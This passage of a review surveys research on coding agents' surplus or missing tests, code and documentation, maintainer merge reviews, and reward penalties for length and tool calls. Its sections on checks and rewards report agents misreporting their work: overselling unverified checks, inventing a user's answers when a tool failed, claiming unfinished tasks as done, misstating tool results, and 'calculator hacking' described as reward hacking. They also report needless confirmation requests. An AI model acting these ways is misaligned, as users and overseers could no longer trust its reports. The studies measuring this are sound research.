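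GPT-5.6 Sol caught only 38.1% of the faults even when it could also run the correct program, so a vague description doesn't explain the gaps. Raising the model's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of faults caught from 31.3% to 46.5% and the cost per program from $0.45 to $2.40. That is about 11 more faults per program, at less than 20 cents each. These faults were planted, and a real program may contain far fewer, but the extra tests were cheap enough that a team could easily justify them.

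The reference suites are a demanding standard. They contain a median of 679 tests, and earlier researchers built them with a coding agent that could observe the working program. Egashira and colleagues also designed each fault to make a particular reference test fail, so the reference suites catch every fault. An agent's suite could miss many of these narrow faults and still catch most of those users would notice.

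GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies. In the study of extra edits, it added tests to 387 of its 388 successful patches, although tests did not affect the grade. When the whole task was to write tests, it wrote far too few. It may habitually add a few tests to whatever it builds, which would be more than a small fix needs but too few for a large program.

### Where the unneeded code comes from

Agents produced most of their unneeded code while writing the fix. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, 83% came from steps that wrote the fix and 11% from later revisions. Only 154 (about 4%) came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or trying out an idea. This contradicts the hypothesis Goel and colleagues registered before the main experiments, that surplus code is left over from debugging, like the logging line in the `parse_date` example. A language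 model classified the steps and no human audited its labels, but where a second model disagreed, its labels mostly pointed to even less debugging code.

The agents therefore cleaned up after themselves fairly well. Most of the surplus was in what they presented as the solution, so a rule that deletes scratch files and debugging lines would remove very little of it.

The amount of unneeded code depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 80.6% and 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. The surrounding software made little difference. On the same tasks, necessity for Claude Opus 5 was 91.0% in Copilot CLI and 90.3% in another Copilot product. By contrast, the destructive actions that Qu and colleagues studied varied greatly between products that used the same model.

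Such a stable difference between models suggests that their training or design contributes to it, but not that the reward for passing tests is responsible. That reward would be the same for both models' successful patches. The difference could come from the code they learned from, other rewards, or how each model learned to solve problems.

On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and necessity was −0.59). On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was close to zero. The DeepSWE result is what one would expect if extra code sometimes helps an agent pass hidden tests and nothing penalises the extra code that doesn't help. But the result comes from only 17 models that differ in many ways, and nobody varied their rewards to test this explanation.

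### Removing surplus code afterwards

If most unneeded code is already part of the fix, stopping an agent early shouldn't help much. Goel and colleagues tested this by cutting patches off at the point where the agent's own tests first passed. Among patches that agents had kept editing after that point, the average necessity of the code was 71.0% in the cut-off versions and 70.0% in the finished ones, so stopping early removed very little unneeded code.

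Two other methods removed more. In the self-audit, a model saw its own patch, or in some cases a closely related model's patch, and had to justify every change and drop the ones it couldn't justify. In pruning, a program undid each code block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Neither method used the hidden tests for the bug. The researchers scored both by the stricter standard:

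| Method | Unneeded blocks it removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning is riskier than it appears in the table. The program processed 2,495 patches, but 1,468 of them had only one code block, which it never removed. The roughly 270 failures must have come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke about one in four of the patches it could change. It removed about 400 unneeded blocks, or three for every two patches it broke.

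Most of the wrongly removed blocks did something useful that no available test checked. Pruning by tests has the same weakness as grading by tests, because both treat whatever the tests leave out as worthless. In the self-audit, models can also use the bug report, which may be why they made fewer mistakes. They dropped 40.5% of the blocks that made unrequested changes in behaviour, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developers' behaviour without being required by the task tests. A team that reviews patches by hand could reasonably start with the changes the audit lists as doubtful.

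### Code that agents extend repeatedly

An unneeded block of code may do little harm in one patch but more when later work builds on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs and extend them in stages, 196 in total. At each stage, the agent got new requirements and its own earlier code, but could not see the hidden tests or its previous conversation.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a weight of

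complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 200. It also has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each and 200 together, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent then adds a feature to the large function and raises it to a complexity of 25 and 144 lines, its weight becomes 300 and erosion rises to 0.6.

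Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never wrote a shared helper function. It wrote more code than it needed because it hadn't organised the code it already had.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Average verbosity was 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for the repositories, and average erosion was 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for the repositories. Both measures rose several times faster per stage in the agents' programs than per sampled commit in the repositories. This difference is hard to interpret because one stage adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large one.

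The default prompt may have worsened the problem. It asked for a program that met the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its program passed every test at only 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%. Across the models tested, such prompts mostly improved the initial code but did not stop its later decline.

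The harm from this decline is less clear. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of that stage (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with cost (0.50). Eroded code may still be harder for people to maintain, but the study didn't test that.

### When a document helps an agent

Unlike tests and code, documents are useful only if a person or agent reads them. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, studied the case where the reader is another agent.

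In one experiment, a small program decided whether to allow access by applying a list of rules in the order it received them. The intended policy, stated only in a handwritten description, was instead to apply higher-priority rules first and let a refusal override a permission of equal priority. The researchers asked a small Gemini model to add a function that followed this policy. The model failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. Two other programs with hidden policies gave the same result. A description made no difference when it only restated code that the model could read.

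The document's completeness mattered more than its length. In another test, the model needed five settings that appeared only in the document. It found exactly as many as each version of the document contained, and a 38-word version worked as well as a 664-word version.

Automatic documentation can miss what code was meant to do. The researchers ran OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, on the access-control program. It correctly reported that the program applied rules in order, but this behavior was the opposite of the intended policy. The model failed all four attempts with this documentation and succeeded in all four with the researchers' description. An agent that writes a summary by rereading its own code could have the same problem.

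A description can also stand in for code that an agent can't see. On 11 tasks from SymPy, the researchers withheld the file that needed fixing. The agent's code passed an average of 8% of the tests with only the bug report, and 71% with an optimised description. This could matter in repositories too large for an agent to read in full.

The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the file. In the largest comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 tasks with the bug report alone and 29 when it also had a short description, a difference that could easily be chance. In a comparison on 15 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine with the bug report alone, eight with a short description and four with a full-length one. The researchers suggest that a complete description encourages an agent to rewrite a file when a small edit would do.

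Based on this evidence, the two-page `kernS` summary would help a later agent only if it recorded something missing from the code and the bug report, such as why the maintainers wanted a particular result. Arman and Molybog tested only AI agents, so this may not apply to human readers, who could still save time by reading a summary that repeats the code.

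## What maintainers, users and developers report

Maintainers judge a patch on much more than the task tests, so their reviews can show what agents neglect as well as what they overdo. In August 2025, *Research Update* from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with manual reviews of the same work. METR's agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours.

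### Too few tests and too little documentation

The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of runs (give or take 19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches to decide whether the projects could merge them, meaning accept them into their code, without substantial further work. None was ready, including the four that had passed the tests. The reviewers recorded five kinds of fault:

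| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests for major components | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Inadequate tests and missing documentation were among the most common faults, which counts against the simple claim that agents test and document too much. The results better fit the prediction that agents neglect what isn't measured, because passing patches did much better than failing ones only on the core function, which the hidden tests cover.

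METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. The estimate is rough because the staff who made it hadn't written the original code.

The review was better at finding neglect than excess because it had categories for missing tests and documents but none for superfluous ones, which could be recorded only under "other problems". Tests can also be numerous but inadequate, and a long summary can still omit the documentation that the project requires.

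An agent that neglects tests can still write surplus code. In one stdlib task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. Its version began with three argument type checks that the human version didn't have. None of the human tests uses an argument of the wrong type, so the checks were unneeded edits.

The sample has only four passing patches. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample that small would contain none that were ready about 6% of the time. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic agent with few specialised tools. METR didn't vary the model's training, so the review can't show whether a reward for passing tests caused the neglect.

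### Four maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, for which it paid four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the task tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

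Reviewers don't always agree about what is good enough, so the maintainers also judged 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below test scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

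The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject a perfectly good AI patch as often as they rejected the human ones. The 68% is also uncertain, because a sample of 47 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 55% would leave a gap of about 17 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact figure.

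For most of the patches they rejected, the maintainers gave a main reason. Some patches contained a bug or didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the study counts as poor code quality.

The reasons for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. This is what we would expect if developers had improved what tests measure and neglected the rest. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so better test scores don't have to come at the expense of code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

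The gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates may be widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but that difference is significant only at the 10% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The study can't show whether agents test too much or too little, because METR removed stray debugging files before the review and asked maintainers to ignore their usual requirements for tests. Both decisions were fair to the agents, which had no instructions to tidy up or to include proper tests. But they set aside tests, which Goel and colleagues found made up most of the extra edits on this benchmark. If the `kernS` patch had been in the sample, METR might well have deleted its four scratch test files before any maintainer saw them.

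METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, on old issues whose human fixes they may have recognised. The study covers a quarter of the benchmark's projects and one agent program.

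The two studies also differ in task size. The human patches averaged over 500 changed lines in the first study and about 17 in the second. A large change usually needs more tests and documentation, which may be one reason that none of the patches in the first study was ready to merge.

### Summary files that nobody requested

Other users complain that agents write documentation they don't want. A user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, started a forum thread titled *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown "Work Summary" Files?* After one change to a notification system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had created five files in Markdown, a simple text format: an overview, a full implementation description, flow diagrams, a message template reference and a deployment guide. The user wanted none of them, had to delete them by hand, and would have preferred a few bullet points in the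 chat.

Others in the thread had worse experiences. One had to stop a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it kept producing files with names like `FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md`. Another described a session in which Claude wrote reports about work it had supposedly done, even though it hadn't written any code. One person defended the files, saying they help the agent remember the context.

Rubanskyi (2025) made a similar complaint about Atlassian's coding agent, Rovo Dev, on the company's forum. *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md* reports that the agent sometimes created two or three new documents with more than 60 lines after changes of about 20 lines. These documents nearly duplicated the plan and summary that the agent had already displayed on the screen.

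These threads illustrate the complaint but don't show how common it is. They are still evidence about the files' value, because the people who had to read or delete the files thought they weren't worth having. A later agent might benefit from the files, as the defender in the Cursor thread suggested. Arman and Molybog's experiments suggest this is likely only if a file records something the agent can't find in the code. The deployment guide might have done so, but a near copy of the screen output from a 20-line change probably wouldn't have.

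The users disagreed about the cause. Rubanskyi had no custom rules and suspected the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. A Cursor user who also had no relevant rules blamed the model, because earlier versions of Sonnet and two versions of Claude Opus hadn't behaved this way. Someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff replied that the behavior was a known issue with Claude models and recommended a rule that forbids summary files.

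The same habit appears in two products, so a quirk in one product's prompt is less likely to explain it fully. But even if the habit comes from the model, a user can't tell whether a reward caused it.

### How Anthropic changed its instructions

Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude 4 models, in an edition from around October 2025, acknowledges that the models may create extra files as a temporary scratchpad while they test and revise code. The guide says this can improve results, and that users who dislike the clutter can tell the agent to delete the files at the end.

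The guide describes Sonnet 4.5 as less verbose than earlier models and warns that it may skip summaries after using a tool. A model can write little in the chat and still create long files, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the forum complaints. The guide gives no counts for chat output or files.

Some of its advice calls for more documentation. For tasks too long for one context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), it recommends progress notes and a structured list of tests so that the agent can resume its work later. The notes have a clear purpose there, but a product that asked for them on every task could easily end up with a progress report on a 20-line change.

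The guide also warns that Claude 4 models can focus too much on making tests pass and neglect finding a general solution. It suggests a prompt that tells the model to handle all valid inputs and reminds it that tests don't define the solution.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) quotes part of the old system prompt for Claude Code. In it, Anthropic told the agent to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and not to create planning, decision or analysis documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic knew this was sometimes bad advice, since complex code may need a longer explanation, but kept the rule because older models' comments were often incorrect. By July 2026, it had changed its approach for newer models.

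For models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt. The new version replaces the ban with an instruction to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has. Anthropic also moved detailed verification guidance into a separate file that the agent opens when needed.

The old rule is fairly good evidence that Anthropic considered unrequested documents a problem in earlier models. Because of it, someone who used only Claude Code might never have noticed the habit that users of other products complained about.

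The evidence that newer models no longer need the rule is weaker. Anthropic reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut, but evaluations that score only whether code works wouldn't detect excess comments or files. Counts of both before and after the change would be much more informative, but Anthropic doesn't publish them. Its explanation, that newer models have better judgement, is plausible.

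Its staff also found contradictory instructions in their own use of Claude Code. A single request could include both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the instructions came from the system prompt, the user and other instruction files. An agent that writes too much in that case may simply have followed one instruction over another.

### Checks performed, checks reported and useful checks

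People also depend on an agent's reports to learn what it has checked. If the `kernS` agent writes that all tests pass, a reader might want to know whether it ran them, whether the statement matches the result, and whether the tests could have exposed a fault. These questions can have different answers. In Kim's crystal experiment, an agent did repeat its calculation, but the repetition could not have revealed the missing ions.

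In August 2026, researchers published a study of how often agents' reports are misleading in real use. They examined about 8,600 sessions, some from their own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. They looked for overselling, defined as a message that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more verified than the session record supports.

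A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session. It listed the agent's claims and searched the record for the command or output that supported each one. A claim counted as overselling if the record contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have done a verification it never did. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap, so a general "let me know if you hit issues" didn't count. The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant or the consequences serious, such as untested code going into live use. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case against each severe finding and could overturn it.

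Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. That figure excludes milder cases, and the researchers found it hard to detect agents that misled by omission. But it includes sessions where a misleading claim was later corrected, so some users would have learned the truth before relying on the claim. The comparison with human judgement was limited to a small hand-labelled set and spot checks.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer all 16 times. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved the results as the user's decisions. The user found out only after asking where the answers had come from. This file was worse than an unnecessary summary because later work would have followed decisions the user had never made.

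In a milder example, an agent tested whether a web application could store and search a user's notes, and both functions worked. Its summary also listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working", although the agent hadn't checked the link and couldn't see the page without logging in. The claim was probably true, since the agent had written the link and deployed the code.

In a third session, an agent restored a missing entry in a configuration file and ran 256 tests. It accurately reported that all of them passed and that it had left out eight others. Running the tests was useful because one of them had been failing, which was why the user had asked for the fix.

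The same kind of grader could encourage both long summaries and overselling, even though overselling can look like the opposite of excess checking because the agent claims more verification than it has done. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent earns as much credit for claiming that the tests pass as for running them. The measurement can't test this explanation, because it includes no information about how the models were trained.

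### When a developer blames the reward

OpenAI has measured some related behaviour in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to grade responses from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
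|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished the task without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 207 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 35 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task | 45 | 18 |

All of these are below 0.3% of responses. They can't be compared with the 1.8% for coding agents, because a session contains many responses and OpenAI's sample excluded its coding product, Codex.

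Needless requests for confirmation are a form of excess checking that burdens the user. They became less common between the two models, while the use of the browser as a calculator became more common. When the model uses the browser this way, it calls a tool but looks nothing up, so a count of tool calls would include searches that never took place.

Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and describe it as a new form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The reward hacking label is weak evidence that training rewarded the behaviour, because neither document identifies the reward or compares the model with one trained without that reward.

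The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and traced the habit to a reward signal meant to identify good answers. The signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures in a personality setting called "Nerdy". That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other settings.

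The goblins show that a habit accidentally encouraged by a reward can appear where that reward never applied, although this habit is unrelated to checking or documentation. They also show what a developer can find out with access to its own training. OpenAI removed the faulty signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company told Codex in its instructions not to mention goblins unless they were clearly relevant.

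To a user, that instruction would look much like Claude Code's old rule against unrequested documents. Both suppress a habit, and a user couldn't tell from either one what caused it. OpenAI has said that a reward caused the goblins, but Anthropic gave no cause for the documents in its account of the old rule.

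## Charging for length, checks and cost

An instruction like Claude Code's old rule against unrequested documents doesn't change the reward. A developer who controls the training can change it by subtracting a penalty for tokens, checks or tool calls, so that a correct result earns less if the agent used more of them. In the earlier example, where an agent ran ten checks although three were best, a penalty equal to the true cost of each check would make three the most rewarding number. Real training is more complicated because each update depends on how an answer compares with other answers to the same question.

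### When a charge discourages a correct answer

Suppose a reasoning model writes two correct answers, with 2 and 40 rechecks, and two wrong ones. The developer charges only the correct answers for their rechecks. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

| Answer | Reward at 0.01 per recheck | Advantage | Reward at 0.02 per recheck | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
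| Correct, 2 rechecks | 0.98 | +1.40 | 0.96 | +1.69 |
| Correct, 40 rechecks | 0.60 | +0.49 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.73 |

At the lower charge, the long correct answer scores above the average of about 0.40, so training still encourages it. At the higher charge, it scores below the average of 0.29, so training makes a correct answer less likely. The switch happens at a charge of about 0.017 per recheck.

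The developer may want this, since the model has already found a shorter correct answer. But the short answer could have been a lucky guess, and the model could be reliable because of the rechecks.

In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this effect the main reason that length penalties lower accuracy. In their example, a penalty changes the advantage of a long correct answer from 1 to −0.17. Their method compares correct answers only with each other and gives each a positive weight that shrinks with length. If the two correct answers above have 1,200 and 5,000 tokens and the maximum is 8,000, the mildest setting they tried gives weights of 1.44 and 0.56. The strongest gives 1.98 and 0.02, so the long answer has almost no effect on training, but training never discourages it.

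On four sets of maths problems, this method shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 51% and reduced accuracy by 2.6%, compared with the same method without a length penalty. A more conventional length penalty, measured the same way, shortened answers by 38% and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the negative advantages may not explain the whole difference.

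### Charging for the whole answer

If a developer charges wrong answers for length too, a model that cannot solve a problem does best by giving up quickly. Many designs therefore charge only after success. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

where γ is a small number. This doesn't fully protect accuracy. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) charged only correct answers, so as not to discourage effort on hard problems, but found that the model could still give up accuracy for brevity. Its developers then applied the charge only when a large enough share of the answers in a group was correct.

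An even simpler method is truncation, in which the system cuts off answers at a fixed length and an unfinished answer gets no reward. *DLER* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, reports output more than 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods for shortening answers. It attributes earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than crude penalties.

Crude length penalties can reduce accuracy, though. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a static penalty severely reduced accuracy on hard problems such as those from AIME. A penalty that varied between steps cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens, while average accuracy stayed at 53.4%.

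Whether a length penalty works also depends on what the model can already do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same penalty to two versions of a model. It worked on the version with more initial training, which could already give correct answers of medium length, and failed on the earlier version, which couldn't. A penalty can make a model favor a shorter successful method, but only once the model has found one.

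### Charging only for what follows the answer

A penalty on total length discourages useful reasoning as well as surplus rechecks. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to penalize only the rechecks, using an anchor-based process reward that counts only what a model writes after first reaching its final answer. In a small reasoning model's answers to MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one about 96% of the time. Across six sets of problems, about 40% of the model's reasoning came after it first reached its final answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

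A program finds the point, called the anchor, in four steps:

1. It splits the reasoning into sentences and takes the model's own final answer as the reference.
2. It finds every sentence containing an expression mathematically equal to that answer.
3. It keeps a sentence only if it has a concluding word such as "therefore", or if the next sentence has a checking phrase such as "double-check". This filters out numbers that match by coincidence.
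4. The end of the earliest remaining sentence is the anchor. If no sentence remains, the program charges nothing.

The reasoning after the anchor is the answer-stable tail. The reward is

1 − β × (tokens in the tail) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model first writes 15, rechecks, and corrects this to 12. The anchor is the first 12, so the recheck that found the mistake doesn't lower the reward. Another recheck that confirms 12 falls in the tail and does lower it, by 0.04 if the recheck takes 200 tokens and β is 0.0002. Rechecking at that point therefore raises the expected reward only if it has more than about a 4% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one.

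Chang and colleagues used that value for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.0005 for one with 7 billion. At the higher value, a correct answer whose tail exceeds 2,000 tokens gets a negative reward, which is worse than the reward for a wrong answer. A typical tail in their training samples had about 1,400 tokens.

They also trained a language model to find the anchor. It chose the right sentence in 66% of 500 test cases, and most of its errors were small. The rules led to slightly higher accuracy, so the final models used them.

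The choice of training algorithm mattered too. When every answer in a group is correct, only the charge separates their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the charge. Four correct answers with 2, 2, 40 and 40 rechecks get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 whether the charge per recheck is 0.001 or 0.02. A tiny charge therefore affects training as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues used DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. But the charge then has no effect on questions the model always gets right, where rechecks are least useful.

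They compared their models with published ones from other teams. The table averages their results over five sets of maths problems:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 5,195 | 55.2% | 4,931 |
| Charge relative to other correct answers | 47.6% | 4,060 | 59.2% | 4,041 |
| Budget stated in the prompt (L1) | 51.4% | 2,436 | 60.8% | 2,773 |
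| Target that varies with difficulty (Laser-DE) | 49.5% | 3,208 | 63.2% | 2,783 |
| Truncation (DLER) | 54.9% | 2,508 | 64.6% | 2,196 |
| Anchor-based reward | 52.0% | 2,449 | 61.6% | 2,137 |

The anchor-based reward roughly halved the length and beat most of the alternatives. But plain truncation was about three percentage points more accurate at both model sizes and used only 2–3% more tokens. The anchor-based reward did cut more of the tail it targets, which made up 14% of the smaller model's reasoning, compared with 23% under truncation. The teams trained their models differently, so the table can't isolate the effect of each penalty.

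The gains in accuracy also depend on the test's limit of 8,192 tokens. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the limit before it finished reasoning in 351 of 480 attempts at 2024 AIME problems. Shorter reasoning let models finish more often, so the gains don't show that they would do better with unlimited space.

### Budgets stated in advance

A fixed penalty on effort sets the same trade-off between accuracy and effort for every task, whereas a stated budget lets the user choose. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tried this without training, by showing an agent at each step how many tool calls it had used and how many remained.

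In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues found that two small models struggled to succeed within a budget even with this information. They then trained the models with budgets on tokens, tool calls or steps, mainly in AppWorld, where agents complete requests by writing Python code. Budget sizes varied randomly between tasks.

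The rewards differed in how they treated agents that exceeded their budget. Suppose an agent has a budget of ten steps and solves the task in twelve. Under one rule it earns nothing, the same as for a failure. Under a harsher rule it earns −1, which is worse than failing within the budget. Other rules deduct more the further the agent goes over. Most rules let the agent finish, because it can still learn how to solve the task from a success that exceeds the budget.

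Agents trained with penalties for overspending succeeded within budget much more often than untrained agents or agents trained on success alone. The improvement extended to budgets they hadn't seen in training and to a new benchmark. The fixed reward of −1 generally kept agents within budget most reliably, while a smooth penalty that began at the limit most often gave the highest success rate for a given budget.

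This comes close to the experiment needed to show that a reward causes a behaviour. The agents trained on success alone shared the others' starting model, prompts, budget information and random seed, and nearly all the versions differed only in the reward. The difference in spending is therefore good evidence of the reward's effect. But Lamb and colleagues measured total spending, so the result doesn't show how many checks the agents dropped or whether those checks were useful.

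### Charging coding agents and tool users

Training on success alone can also raise a coding agent's spending. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on 640 programming tasks. One version of each got a reward only for passing the task tests. Another used HERO, their method for also rewarding efficiency. The results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three repetitions, were:

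| Model | Training | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 32.8% | 4.5 million |
| 4B | Success only | 37.4% | 6.8 million |
| 4B | HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 million |
| 9B | None | 45.0% | 4.5 million |
| 9B | Success only | 47.0% | 5.9 million |
| 9B | HERO | 49.2% | 3.5 million |
| 35B | None | 57.2% | 2.9 million |
| 35B | Success only | 59.2% | 5.2 million |
| 35B | HERO | 60.6% | 2.7 million |

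Success-only training increased token use by 31–79%, and token use also rose on a benchmark covering other programming languages. HERO solved slightly more tasks without this increase, so many of the extra tokens were unnecessary. They could have gone to reading files or failed attempts as well as to checks.

HERO has safeguards against the problem in the four-answer example. It compares a run's token use only with that of runs that had the same outcome, and it applies a penalty only if more than 60% of the attempts at a task succeed. With two correct answers out of four, there would be no penalty. The penalty reaches half strength at an 80% success rate and full strength at 100%, and it can never make a successful run's advantage negative.

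HERO also penalises turns in which the model's choice of words was unusually predictable. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that such turns were more likely to contain repeated tool calls, excessive exploration or faulty commands. The penalty could discourage identical reruns like the `kernS` agent's, but it could also discourage a routine final test, which might be just as predictable and still be worth running. HERO combines several changes, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

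Agents can fail to answer almost every question if the reward favours steps instead of results. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a chemistry agent with a reward for making the tool calls on a reference list and no penalty for other calls. The agent made 18.3 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.2, and it ran out of calls before answering in 97% of cases. Adding a term for precision (the share of calls that belonged on the list) brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of the reference. This agent is more like the boat that circled the green blocks than like the `kernS` agent, because every extra call was another chance to earn reward.

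A small, unreviewed student project at Stanford found a similar failure in code repair. The students trained a tiny controller to decide when a fixed language model should edit, test or stop. They trained it five times with each of three rewards and tested it on 29 problems. With a reward for success alone, the controller solved about 74% and called the language model 4.8 times per problem. Subtracting a cost from that reward gave 78% and 3.4 calls, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. With added bonuses and penalties for individual steps, including a bonus for testing after an edit, the controller solved no problems in any of its five runs. It kept testing and rarely stopped to submit. The experiment covers only one set of bonuses. A single call to the language model without the controller solved 79%.

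Developers can also exempt some tool calls from the penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows 50% more calls than the reference solution, so an agent can make six calls without penalty when the reference solution uses four. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a second model judge each call and penalizes only unnecessary ones, where a call is unnecessary if a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. By that definition, testing a simple bug fix would usually be unnecessary, even when the test is quick and could catch a mistake.

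### Comparing accuracy and cost

Comparisons of cost at similar accuracy, like the one Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024, are easier to read on a plot of accuracy against cost. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the maths results above, the original models are not on the frontier, but truncation and the anchor-based reward both are, because one is more accurate and the other produces slightly shorter output.

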